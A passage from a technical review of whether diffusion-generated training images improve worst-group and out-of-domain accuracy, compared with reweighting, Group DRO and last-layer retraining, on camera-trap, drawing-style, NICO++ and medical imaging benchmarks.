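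As with ASPIRE, generated images could still have an advantage over reused training images because the network has not seen them before. Holding out real images has the same benefit but leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when a group has only 56 images.

### Choosing the settings without labels

A method that uses no group labels must also be tuned without them. SAGE has at least two settings that matter: the number of images per merged cluster in the refitting set, and the threshold for merging clusters.

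WGA varies considerably with the number of images generated per merged cluster. Luo and colleagues tried 8, 12 and 16 on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, these gave a WGA of 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9%, so 12 images beat 8 by 4.5 points and 16 by 2.7. On MetaShift, WGA varied by 10.8 points across 2, 4 and 6 images. These differences are larger than SAGE's 0.8-point lead over DISC on Waterbirds and its 5.6-point lead on MetaShift.

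The appendix describes how the number of images per cluster works but gives neither a rule for choosing it nor the value used for the main results. The reported comparison uses test accuracy. If Luo and colleagues picked the value from those test scores, SAGE's results are too optimistic and depend indirectly on the test set's group labels.

The same question applies to the merging threshold. SAGE merges two clusters if the similarity of their tokens exceeds a multiple of the average similarity within the class. The multiple is 2.5 on Waterbirds and 4.0 on the other two datasets, and the paper doesn't explain how these values were chosen.

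Some selection rules need no group labels. EVaLS divides the validation images into artificial groups based on the ERM network's predictions and chooses the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst of these groups. uLA does something similar with the predictions of its deliberately biased classifier. SAGE could hold out some training images and use its own clusters as the groups, although clusters of 25 images would give very noisy estimates. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which worked well in Yang and colleagues' experiments, would be simpler.

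## Domain-shift suites: camera traps, drawing styles and new contexts

Waterbirds and CelebA include some training images from every group in the test set. Domain-shift benchmarks instead test a classifier on places, drawing styles or contexts that may be missing from its training data. Generated images have raised accuracy on these benchmarks by up to 17 points over ordinary training, but two of the three main studies did not compare them with Group DRO, reweighting or last-layer retraining. The third took its baseline results from an earlier benchmark, and its worst-group accuracy was 6 points higher with generated images than with the best of these methods, a difference that sampling error could explain.

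### What reweighting can do without images of the test domain

Reweighting by group minimizes

Σ_g w_g Σ_{i in g} ℓ_i(θ),

where w_g is the weight of group g and ℓ_i is the loss on image i. If a group has no training images, its inner sum is zero whatever its weight. Group DRO has the same limitation because it cannot measure the loss of a group without images. Last-layer retraining can help only if the refitting set contains the missing group or if the existing features already suit it.

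How much reweighting can still achieve depends on what is missing:

- **A combination of class and context.** A training set might have no sheep in water but plenty of other animals there. Balancing the combinations that do occur can still weaken the link between class and context.
- **A whole domain, with several others available.** Balancing the images from many cameras can discourage a network from associating a species with one camera's background, but it adds no information about a new camera.
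- **Every domain except one.** If all the training images are photographs, each class has a single group, so reweighting by group only balances the classes.

ImageNetBG and Living17, two datasets in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, are the most extreme examples of the last case. Neither has group labels, and the classes within each are the same size, so reweighting gives every image the same weight. Reweighting and ERM had identical WGA, 76.8% on ImageNetBG and 27.7% on Living17.

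### Camera traps

Ecologists use camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, to monitor wildlife. The iWildCam task in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for realistic domain shifts, trains a classifier on images from some cameras and tests it on others. A fixed camera photographs the same background every time, and networks learn to rely on that background. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that this reliance makes tests on new images from the training cameras greatly overstate accuracy at new locations.

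Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, tried to vary the backgrounds with a method called ALIA:

1. Caption the images automatically and have a language model condense a sample of 200 captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings, such as "in a forest in the dark".
2. Edit the training images with Stable Diffusion to match each description.
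3. Discard edits that CLIP does not recognize as showing the right kind of subject.
4. Discard edits that a classifier trained on the original images labels too confidently. If its label is correct, the edit probably changed little. If it is wrong, the edit may have damaged the animal.

They used a subset of iWildCam with 6,052 training images, six kinds of animal and a class for empty scenes. The test images came from two new cameras. The table gives accuracy over all test images, not WGA. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another, and RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations.

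| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 67.5 |
| With RandAugment | 73.0 |
| With real images from other new cameras | 74.1 |
| With images generated from text alone | 75.6 |
| With CutMix | 77.6 |
| With ALIA edits | 84.9 |

ALIA's edits raised accuracy 10.8 points more than the same number of real images did. This does not show that edited images are better than real ones, because ALIA had information about the test locations that no baseline had. For this dataset, Dunlap and colleagues wrote the descriptions from empty photographs taken by the two test cameras, whereas the added real images came from different cameras. They acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

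The result also depends on the editing model. With InstructPix2Pix, which follows instructions such as "put the zebra in a grassy field", accuracy was 76.2%, slightly below CutMix.

Plain accuracy reflects little about performance on the rarer animals here. Impalas and elephants make up more than three-quarters of the test images, while the 47 giraffes make up about 0.6%, so a classifier could miss every giraffe and lose only about half a point. With about 8,500 test images, the binomial standard error is 0.4 points, but this excludes variation in accuracy between locations, which cannot be measured with only two cameras.

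Dunlap and colleagues did not test Group DRO, last-layer retraining or any form of reweighting. Class balancing would have been an especially useful baseline because empty scenes make up 37% of the training set but only 1.5% of the test set. A network trained on so many empty scenes may too readily label a hidden animal as empty, and giving that class less weight could correct this without a generator. Tuning may have made the problem worse, because Dunlap and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by the baseline's accuracy on a validation set in which 71% of the images were empty scenes. They used the same settings for every method.

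Researchers can also change the background without a generative model. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) describes cutting out the animals and pasting them onto real empty scenes. The full iWildCam training set has 48,021 of these scenes. One version pastes each animal only onto scenes from cameras that have photographed its species, which avoids putting animals in implausible habitats.

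Camera-trap classifiers have improved since ALIA. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports 90.1% accuracy on 27,678 images from datasets not used in training. Accuracy ranged only from 89.4% to 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland. The 95% interval for overall accuracy, 89.4% to 90.8%, comes from resampling camera sites instead of single images, so it reflects differences between locations. The species and images differ from those in iWildCam, so the score is not directly comparable with ALIA's.

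That system first finds each animal with a detector and then classifies the cropped image, which removes much of the background that ALIA is meant to vary. *Standing on Open Shoulders* cites a large comparison in which cropping improved macro-F1 (a score combining precision and recall, averaged over species) by around 25%. A generative method now needs to improve on a classifier that already uses crops.

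The more recent *Data Augmentation for Image Classification Using Generative AI* (Rahat, 2025) reports a 23.5% improvement in accuracy on out-of-distribution images over baseline models. This does not settle the question, because it is a single figure for experiments on ImageNet, iWildCam and a collection of bird photographs.

### ALIA on a fully biased bird dataset

Dunlap and colleagues also tested ALIA on a small version of Waterbirds with 874 landbirds on land, 265 waterbirds on water and no minority images. The validation set had none either, so standard DFR could not have used it to correct the bias.

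ALIA reached a class-balanced accuracy of 71.4%, about 7 points above the other augmentation methods. Class-balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on landbirds and waterbirds. Each class of test birds is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so this figure is also the mean accuracy over the four groups, and WGA cannot be higher. For example, if the classifier were right on 95% of the birds on their usual backgrounds, it would be right on only about 48% of the birds on the opposite backgrounds.

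Adding 839 real minority images worked better than ALIA. Dunlap and colleagues say in the notes to their code that they reduced the dataset to exaggerate the gains from real data. They also say they reran their experiments after finding a software bug. In the new runs, standard augmentation beat ALIA on ordinary bird classification.

The confidence filter may have removed some of the most useful edits. When ALIA moves a waterbird into a forest, a network that relies on the background will confidently label it a landbird, and the filter treats that error as a sign that the edit damaged the bird. The confidence and CLIP filters together raised class-balanced accuracy only from 70.2% to 71.4%, which is within the variation between runs. By contrast, training with AutoBackSwap's cut-and-paste edits gave a WGA of 92.2% without minority training images, though with about four times as many majority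 images.

### Drawing styles and single-domain training

PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Office-Home shows everyday objects as artwork, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on one domain at a time, tested it on the others and averaged the results across training domains. They also used DomainNet, which has six visual styles, and NICO++, whose domains are contexts such as grass, water and dim light.

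To create the missing domains, they partly covered each training image in noise and had Stable Diffusion remove it while following a prompt such as "a sketch of an elephant". They then trained with ERM on the original and edited images. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains, not WGA. Its second column of scores shows the best of ten other methods on each dataset, and its last column the best of four ways of writing the prompts.

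| Dataset | ERM | Best other method | Edits, simple prompts | Edits, best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.0 | 68.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 |
| Office-Home | 61.9 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| NICO++ | 70.0 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| DomainNet | 25.3 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

The gain over ERM ranges from 16 points on PACS to less than 3 on Office-Home, where real images retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data did better than generated ones. The ten other methods were augmentation and domain-generalization techniques, and did not include Group DRO, reweighting or DFR. With one training domain, Group DRO and reweighting could have balanced only the classes. DFR could have done more if it had refitted the last layer on images from the test domains.

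The prompts named the test domains, which gave generation an advantage, so Yuan and colleagues repeated the PACS experiment without generating the style they were about to test. Average accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%, but the effect differed by training domain. With photographs as the training domain, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.5%, just below the 58.4% of the best other method. With sketches, it rose from 73.8% to 80.6%. They do not explain the rise.

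The prompts leave out the target style, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of web images that probably includes all four styles. The comparison with ERM therefore measures the benefit of that extra training data as well as of the editing method. The scores also come from an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they do not show what current networks can achieve on PACS or Office-Home.

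### Missing combinations in NICO++

GRSSL was tested on a fox-and-wolf subset of NICO++. The full version has 60 classes in six contexts, which makes 360 groups. The largest group has 811 training images, and some groups have none. *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2023) generated enough images to bring every group up to 811. This took about 229,000 images (360 × 811, minus the 62,657 real ones), so nearly four-fifths of the combined training set was generated.

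Their method favors images that an existing classifier finds difficult. They first train a classifier f on the real images. A diffusion model then turns noise into an image in small steps, each of which follows the direction

∇ log p(x) + γ ∇ log p(y | x) + ω ∇H(f(x)).

The first term makes the image x look realistic, and the second makes it look like class y. The third increases the entropy H of the classifier's predictions, which is zero if the classifier assigns all probability to one class and log 60 ≈ 4.1 if it assigns equal probability to all 60. If ω is too large, the image may no longer show the right class. To keep the style close to the dataset's, the generator also receives a random real image of the same class. Finally, a new classifier trains on the real and generated images.

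The baselines came from Yang and colleagues, who tuned every method the same way and averaged three runs. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues listed Group DRO and classifier retraining (CRT), which refits the last layer on rebalanced training images. They left out reweighting, oversampling and DFR, which Yang and colleagues had also tested. The table includes these three, using the scores from runs with known groups.

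| Training | WGA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.6 | 84.5 |
| Group DRO | 37.8 | 83.2 |
| Oversampling by group | 40.0 | 84.8 |
| Loss weights by group | 41.9 | 85.7 |
| DFR | 23.7 | 75.6 |
| CRT | 43.3 | 85.2 |
| ERM with images generated from text alone | 32.7 | 86.0 |
| ERM with entropy-guided images | 49.2 | 85.3 |

Entropy-guided images raised worst-group accuracy 5.9 points above CRT and 11.6 above ERM. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report a gain of more than 14 points over ERM because they used ERM's score of 35.0% from runs without group labels. Guiding the generator by the classifier's loss instead gave 45.6%, and guiding it by how unusual an image is for its class gave 40.8%.

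Images generated from text alone gave every group the same number of training images, but WGA was still lower than with ERM. The guided images did much better, but they used both feedback from the classifier and a real image as a reference. No NICO++ run used the real image without the feedback, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

DFR probably scored low because it had too little data for refitting. The validation set averages only about 24 images per group, and the size of the smallest group limits the size of a balanced set. When Yang and colleagues ran DFR without group labels, balancing only the classes, its WGA was 38.0%.

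The test groups are also small, averaging 49 images. At an accuracy of 45%, a group of that size has a standard error of 7.1 points, more than the lead over CRT. The worst groups may be even smaller. Four of Yang and colleagues' methods scored exactly 40.0% in all three runs, which would happen if they classified two of five images correctly. In a group of five, one more correct answer would raise accuracy by 20 points. Taking the lowest of 360 noisy scores makes WGA even less reliable.

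A more recent study, *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026), matched the best worst-group accuracy of 49.2% with the same number of generated images, but did not improve on it. Average accuracy was 85.8%. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 separately on each training image, learning one new word for the object and another for its context, then replaced the context word to place the object in other settings.

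Liang and colleagues report reproducing the earlier feedback method, which would make its result more credible. However, the WGA and average accuracy they list for it match the published figures to the decimal. The baselines without generated images again came from Yang and colleagues' benchmark and omitted reweighting and DFR.

Both generative methods use group labels to decide how many images each group needs and the context names to write the prompts, so they have at least as much group information as Group DRO. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues point out that Group DRO could also train on their generated images, but neither study tested this.

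## Medical images: X-rays, skin lesions and tissue slides

Medical classifiers must work for patient groups that are rare in the training data and at hospitals that are missing from it. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on generated images of tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin conditions. On images from new places, these classifiers did 5% to 64% better than those trained the ordinary way. On tissue slides, however, randomly changing the colors of the real images achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. For X-rays and skin photographs, the paper plots the stronger baselines but does not state the size of the lead over them. It does not test Group DRO or last-layer retraining, which other researchers have used to raise worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays by more than 30 points.

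### Groups and measures in medicine

The spurious attribute in a medical image can be the hospital or scanner it came from. It can also be a treatment device, such as a chest drain, which a network may learn to recognize instead of the disease. Researchers also compare patients by sex, age or skin tone. In those comparisons, a group often includes everyone who shares the attribute, such as all the women, rather than only those who also share a diagnosis.

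Medical papers often report the following measures instead of WGA:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with a disease whom the classifier flags. Its counterpart, specificity, is the share of people without the disease whom the classifier clears.
- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Ties count as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
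- **The fairness gap** is the difference between the best and the worst group on some measure, such as AUC.

When there are two diagnoses and each group combines a diagnosis with an attribute, each group's accuracy is a sensitivity or a specificity. WGA is the lowest of these, so it depends on the threshold above which the classifier reports disease, whereas AUC does not. AUC is also more informative than plain accuracy when few patients have the disease, which is why Ktena and colleagues used it for chest X-rays.

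A high AUC can still hide a shortcut. CXRMultisite, a dataset in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, combines X-rays from two collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. About 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from MIMIC-CXR, and 90% of those without it come from CheXpert. Only 1.7% of the images show pneumonia. The ERM network had an average accuracy of 98.3%, which it could reach by clearing everyone, and a WGA of zero. Its AUC was 0.931. A classifier that knew only the collection would have an AUC of

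0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90.

The first term covers pairs in which knowing only the collection is enough to rank the two patients correctly, and the second covers ties, where both patients come from the same collection. Most of the network's apparent performance could therefore come from recognizing the hospital.

The fairness gap can also mislead, because it can shrink without the model improving for any group. For example, if sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% for women and stays at 70% for men, the gap disappears.

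### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) used a similar pneumonia task to test AFR, the last-layer method that gives more weight to images the network predicts poorly. The X-rays come from CheXpert and a National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, and the source is the spurious attribute. The table gives the results for both tasks.

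| Method | CheXpert and NIH: WGA | Average accuracy | CXRMultisite: WGA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.4 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| JTT | 52.3 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 94.1 |
| AFR | 56.0 | 70.1 | – | – |
| Loss weights by group | – | – | 19.4 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | – | – | 19.3 | 84.0 |
| DFR | 59.8 | 64.2 | 22.2 | 79.3 |

DFR raised WGA by 55 points on the first task, but random guessing would score about 50% in every group. Average accuracy also fell by 31 points, to 64%. Part of that fall was unavoidable because ERM's high average depended on the source of the images. Still, a classifier with 64% accuracy does not recognize pneumonia well. The task leaves far more room for improvement than Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues did not test generated images.

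The CXRMultisite scores are less reliable. The smallest group, patients with pneumonia in CheXpert, has 574 training images and probably about 70 test images. The standard deviation over three runs was 13.7 points for Group DRO and 9.9 for DFR. Yang and colleagues also report a worst-group accuracy of 50.1% for ERM when group labels are unavailable, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 0.0% because ERM does not train on those labels.

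### Race and sex on chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to recognize X-rays with no abnormal findings. The 12 groups combine that label with the patient's sex and race (white, Black or other). For the results in the table, group labels were available on MIMIC-CXR but not on CheXpert, so the methods could balance only the two classes on CheXpert.

| Method | MIMIC-CXR: WGA | MIMIC-CXR: AUC | CheXpert: WGA |
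|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 | 0.852 | 41.7 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 0.854 | 42.1 |
| JTT | 67.3 | 0.849 | 60.4 |
| Loss weights | 71.6 | 0.851 | 73.7 |
| Oversampling | 71.9 | 0.850 | 74.3 |
| Group DRO | 74.4 | 0.837 | 74.7 |
| DFR | 68.9 | 0.849 | 75.8 |

Most of the improvement on CheXpert does not require knowing patients' race or sex. About 90% of the images belong to one class, and balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 32 to 34 points. The rule for when to stop training mattered almost as much. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a WGA 30.9 points below the best possible choice, compared with 0.4 points below when stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy. The 41.7% for standard training (ERM) is a weak baseline, since ERM scored 59.2% in another of Yang and colleagues' experiments.

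On MIMIC-CXR, where the classes are more even, Group DRO gained 5.5 points over ERM. This is more than sampling error would explain if the smallest group has about 920 test images, as its share of the training set suggests. However, the score is biased upward because it too comes from models selected on the test set. DFR gained nothing. The main problem in this dataset is that some kinds of patient are rare, not that race or sex predicts the label. On datasets of this type, balancing the final classifier did not raise WGA on average, while balancing the rest of the network raised it by 1.1 points.

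None of the methods in the table raised AUC on MIMIC-CXR by more than 0.002, and Group DRO lowered it. Balancing can raise WGA by making a network predict one class more often, without changing how it ranks patients. AUC measures that ranking, so a generative method that raised AUC would improve the ranking, which these methods barely did, if at all.

### Refitting the last layer on skin lesions

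In ISIC, the skin-lesion dataset on which Goel and colleagues tested CAMEL, almost half of the benign images show a colored patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested DFR on this dataset in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). DFR needs examples of every group, so they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They refitted the last layer on 60 images per group.

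| Group | Training images | ERM accuracy | DFR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | about 6,600 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Benign, without patch | about 7,800 | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Malignant, without patch | 1,914 | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 0 | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one where ERM is least accurate, which is malignant lesions without a patch, and report that accuracy in this group rose by 21.5 points. Under the usual definition, which takes each model's lowest group accuracy, WGA rose by only 13.3 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group.

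The patches may not explain much of this change. If the ERM network treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have been much less accurate on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, but the two accuracies are almost equal. Either the network relied little on patches or it responded differently to pasted patches than to real ones. DFR may have helped mainly by balancing the classes, since the training set has more than seven benign images for each malignant one. This fits its effect on lesions without patches, where accuracy rose on the malignant ones and fell by 16.6 points on the benign ones.

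The pasted patches may even have created a new cue, because in the refitting set every patch on a malignant lesion is pasted and every patch on a benign lesion is real. The refitted layer could recognize malignant lesions by signs of pasting, much as a network can learn to tell generated images from real ones. This could be why DFR did better on malignant lesions with patches than on those without.

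Le and colleagues also used class activation maps to examine which parts of an image influenced the result. These maps are sums of the network's feature maps, each multiplied by its weight in the last layer. DFR reduced the influence of the patches relative to the lesions but did not always remove it. It set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those of features that respond only to patches. Some of the features it kept respond to the lesion when there is no patch and to the patch when there is one. Refitting the last layer can change the weight of such a feature but not what it responds to. The evidence for these mixed features comes from selected examples, and Le and colleagues caution that activation maps can be inaccurate.

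On ISIC, CAMEL, which trains on generated images, scored 12.5 points higher than Group DRO. Last-layer retraining (DFR) reached 77.7%, almost the same as CAMEL, though on a different test set. Group DRO had no images of malignant lesions with patches to learn from, while DFR had 60 edited ones.

### How Ktena and colleagues used generated images

Ktena and colleagues followed the same steps in all three fields:

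1. Train a diffusion model on the labeled images and, in two of the fields, on unlabeled ones too. For each image, the model receives the diagnosis and sometimes an attribute such as the hospital or the patient's sex. Missing labels become zeros.
2. Generate images with the same mix of diagnoses as the real data. If the model knows the attribute, generate equal numbers for each of its values.
3. Train a classifier with ERM on a mixture of real and generated images, choosing the mixture by performance on validation data.

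If α is the share of real images in the mixture, the classifier minimizes

α × (expected loss on real images) + (1 − α) × (expected loss on generated images).

Reweighting could give the real images the balance that step 2 aims for. If the attribute has K values and p(a | y) is the share of patients with diagnosis y who have the value a, each image needs the weight

1 / (K × p(a | y)).

In one of the skin datasets, the training images show 8,972 women and 115 men. If that ratio held for every diagnosis, reweighting to balance the sexes would count each man's image 78 times as much as each woman's. With 27 possible diagnoses, oversampling would have an average of about four images of men per diagnosis to repeat. Generated images could add variety, but oversampling is the obvious baseline.

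The table summarizes the three experiments. The gains are relative, so an increase in AUC from 0.80 to 0.84 would be 5%.

| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given to the generator | diagnosis, with or without hospital | diagnosis | diagnosis, with or without sex, age or skin tone |
| Additional unlabeled images | from training hospitals | none | from training and test populations |
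| Generated share of classifier's training data | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Baselines that address imbalance | none | focal loss | focal loss, oversampling |
| Measure | accuracy | average AUC | sensitivity for high-risk conditions |
| Gain over ordinary training in a new place | 48.5% | 5.2% | 63.5% |
| Gain over strongest baseline | 3.2% | no figure | no figure |

Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. It is a poor substitute for balancing, at least for WGA. In Yang and colleagues' results on CheXpert, focal loss raised WGA by 0.4 points over ERM, while weighting the classes raised it by 32.

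Ktena and colleagues deliberately trained with ERM, citing earlier work in which no single method consistently beat it when the data changed. They note that other training methods could also use their images. They tuned the classifier's settings on the baseline and kept them for the other methods. This may have put the generative method at a disadvantage, although they did tune its mixture of real and generated images.

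### Tissue slides

The first task is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using small image patches from microscope slides. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so the colors vary. The classifier was trained on 302,436 labeled patches from three hospitals and tested on 85,054 from another, half of them cancerous. The generator was also trained on 1.8 million unlabeled patches from the same three hospitals.

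The best classifier used both generated images and color augmentation, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. At the new hospital, its accuracy was 48.5% higher than without any augmentation, but only 3.2% higher than with color augmentation of the real images. If both figures are relative, color augmentation alone improved on the plain baseline by

1.485 / 1.032 − 1 = 43.9%.

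That is about nine-tenths of the total gain. The plain baseline must also have been weak. Its accuracy was at most 67%, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and guessing would score 50% on this test.

Ktena and colleagues also cut the labeled data from two of the training hospitals to 1,000 or 100 patches while keeping the third hospital's data. Generated images narrowed the accuracy gap between the hospitals and helped most with only 100 labeled patches. The generator still had about 600,000 patches from each of the two hospitals, marked with the hospital but not the diagnosis, so it could learn their staining. The baseline classifiers never saw those patches. Ktena and colleagues did not test oversampling the few labeled patches, which would have been a natural comparison.

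The test set is large enough that the binomial standard error is only about 0.1 points at 90% accuracy. But it comes from a single hospital, so it can't be used to estimate how much the 3.2% advantage would vary between hospitals.

### Chest X-rays

Ktena and colleagues trained both the generator and the baseline classifiers for chest X-rays on 201,055 CheXpert images. The generator's training data included images with uncertain labels, which they excluded when training classifiers, but no images from the test hospital. They tested the classifiers on 17,723 NIH images for five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

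A classifier trained only on generated images had an average AUC 5.2% higher than the baseline, a network pretrained on JFT, Google's private collection of photographs. The improvement was 21.1% for an enlarged heart but marginal for a partly collapsed lung. The difference in AUC between men and women fell by 44.6%, or 0.031. If both figures refer to the same gap, it shrank from about 0.070 to 0.039.

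This benefit must come from something other than balancing men and women, such as greater variety in the generated images or a regularizing effect, because the generator received only the diagnosis. There was also little imbalance to correct. Women make up 41% of the training images, so reweighting by sex would give them a weight of 1.23 and men 0.84. In ASPIRE's experiments, the Gowal images likewise raised WGA without targeting any shortcut.

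This is the study's best evidence for generation, because reweighting probably could not have achieved the same result. The methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison hardly changed AUC on MIMIC-CXR, although those tests used images from the same hospital as the training set. Training only on generated images also prevents the classifier from learning to tell real images from generated ones.

On CheXpert's own test images, the AUC gap between racial groups fell by 31.7%, but that figure is less certain. The racial categories range from 30 to 6,047 people, and only a minority of people in a small category have any given condition. If the gap covers every category, a few patients could determine which group has the highest or lowest AUC.

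### Skin photographs

The skin classifier distinguishes 27 conditions, of which three types of cancer count as high risk. Ktena and colleagues trained it on labeled images from the United States. The main test uses 6,639 images from Australia, where high-risk conditions are much more common. To study imbalance, they removed most of the men from the training data. This left 8,972 women and either 1,157, 115 or 19 men, according to the preprint of the same title by Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023).

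With 115 men, generated images balanced by sex raised sensitivity for high-risk conditions by 27.3% on American test images and 63.5% on Australian ones. Overall accuracy stayed the same or improved in the skin experiments, so the higher sensitivity did not come simply from classifying more harmless conditions as cancer.

Oversampling men slightly reduced the fairness gap and improved performance, but Ktena and colleagues describe its benefits elsewhere as minimal. They plot the oversampling results without giving numbers. In those plots, generation does better than oversampling on the Australian images, but its 63.5% lead is over the baseline without oversampling.

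Part of the lead may also come from additional data, as with ALIA on camera traps. The generator was trained on unlabeled photographs from the Australian and Colombian test populations, which none of the baselines used. In the X-ray experiment, generated images helped without data from the test hospital, but the gain was much smaller and on a different measure.

On the Australian images, the gap in sensitivity between men and women fell by a reported 4.4 points, or a factor of 7.5, which implies a fall from about 5.1 points to 0.7. Even if every test image showed a high-risk condition, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.2 points at a sensitivity of 50%. The reduction is probably real, but the remaining gap is too small to measure reliably, so the exact factor is uncertain.

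Results by skin tone are harder to assess. Ktena and colleagues report that generated images maintained or improved fairness by skin tone, but the Australian and Colombian tests did not measure this, and the American test set has only 20 people in each of the lightest and darkest of six categories. At 50% accuracy, a group of 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the test could miss a serious problem.

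Three dermatologists examined 488 generated skin images and judged half of them good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, compared with 54% in a separate evaluation of real images. The generated images therefore seem to represent the conditions about as well as real ones do. The generator was trained on fewer than 50 labeled examples of melanoma.

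### Does fairness carry over to new hospitals?

Balancing groups in the training data does not guarantee that a model will be fair on other data. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing demographic shortcuts narrowed fairness gaps on data like the training set while maintaining performance, but the improvement did not transfer to other data. It also reports a trade-off between fairness and other clinically important measures. Ktena and colleagues, by contrast, found smaller gaps between men and women on both the Australian skin images and the NIH X-rays.

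Their explanation is that the classifier learns features of the disease from generated images, instead of features of the hospital or population. In the skin experiments, the network's features differed 18.6% less between datasets with generated images than with standard augmentation. However, RandAugment reduced this difference more than generated images did for every pair of datasets, yet it did not improve sensitivity on the Australian images. More similar features therefore cannot by themselves explain the gains from generated images.

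## Comparing methods given the same group labels and the same outside data

In several of the experiments so far, the generative method had information its baselines lacked, either about the groups or from the images that trained the generator. Among methods with similar group labels, those that train on generated images have no clear lead on Waterbirds or CelebA. On Waterbirds, a stronger pretrained network helps more than generated images do. Last-layer retraining with such a network reaches a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Generated images are more useful when whole groups are missing from the training data, but photographs retrieved from the web might also supply those groups.

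### How few labels are enough

Group DRO requires a spurious-attribute label for every training image, or 162,770 labels for CelebA. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, reduce this requirement to labels for a small part of the validation set. Their method, PG-DRO, trains a classifier on these few labeled images to predict the attribute, then uses its predictions on the training set.

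Unlike standard Group DRO, PG-DRO can divide an image between groups. If the classifier gives a waterbird's background a 70% probability of being land, 70% of the image's loss counts towards waterbirds on land and 30% towards waterbirds on water. If Q_ig is the probability that image i belongs to group g, and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities over all training images, the objective is

minimize over θ: the maximum over g of [ (1/ñ_g) Σ_i Q_ig ℓ_i(θ) + C/√ñ_g ].

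The last term is the same adjustment for group size that Sagawa and colleagues used.

The table gives WGA when all, 10% or 5% of the validation images have group labels.

| Dataset | Validation images with group labels | PG-DRO | SSA | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | all | 91.0 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 90.3 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 89.2 | 87.1 | 76.0 |
| CelebA | all | 90.0 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
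| CelebA | 10% | 90.6 | 90.0 | 81.1 |
| CelebA | 5% | 89.4 | 86.7 | 82.2 |

Five percent is 988 images on CelebA and about 60 on Waterbirds. Only about seven of those 60 would be waterbirds on land, but PG-DRO's attribute classifier needs to recognize land, which it can learn equally well from landbirds on land. Since the class labels are already known, a reliable attribute classifier is enough to find the rare combinations of class and attribute.

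In Ghosal and Li's own runs, Group DRO with labels for every image scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. PG-DRO scored 0.3 and 1.3 points higher, a difference of only two or three photographs on each dataset, so this is not evidence that dividing images between groups helps. PG-DRO did about as well with far fewer labels, which is the more useful result.

Choosing the settings is harder with so few labels. Five percent of CelebA's validation set contains about nine blond men, and an accuracy of 89% measured on so small a group would have a standard error of 10 points. Tuning PG-DRO by worst-group accuracy therefore requires either more labels than training the attribute classifier does or relying on that classifier's predictions.

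### Generating examples of the attribute

A generator can also help to label real images instead of adding to them. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, do this with Concept DRO:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Generate 50 images of each value of the attribute with Stable Diffusion. For Waterbirds, these show bamboo, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes, without birds. For CelebA, they show female and male celebrities.
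3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets by the ERM network's features. Its weights point from one attribute value towards the other, such as from water to land.
4. Measure how closely each real image's features align with that direction, and divide the images into two clusters by this score.
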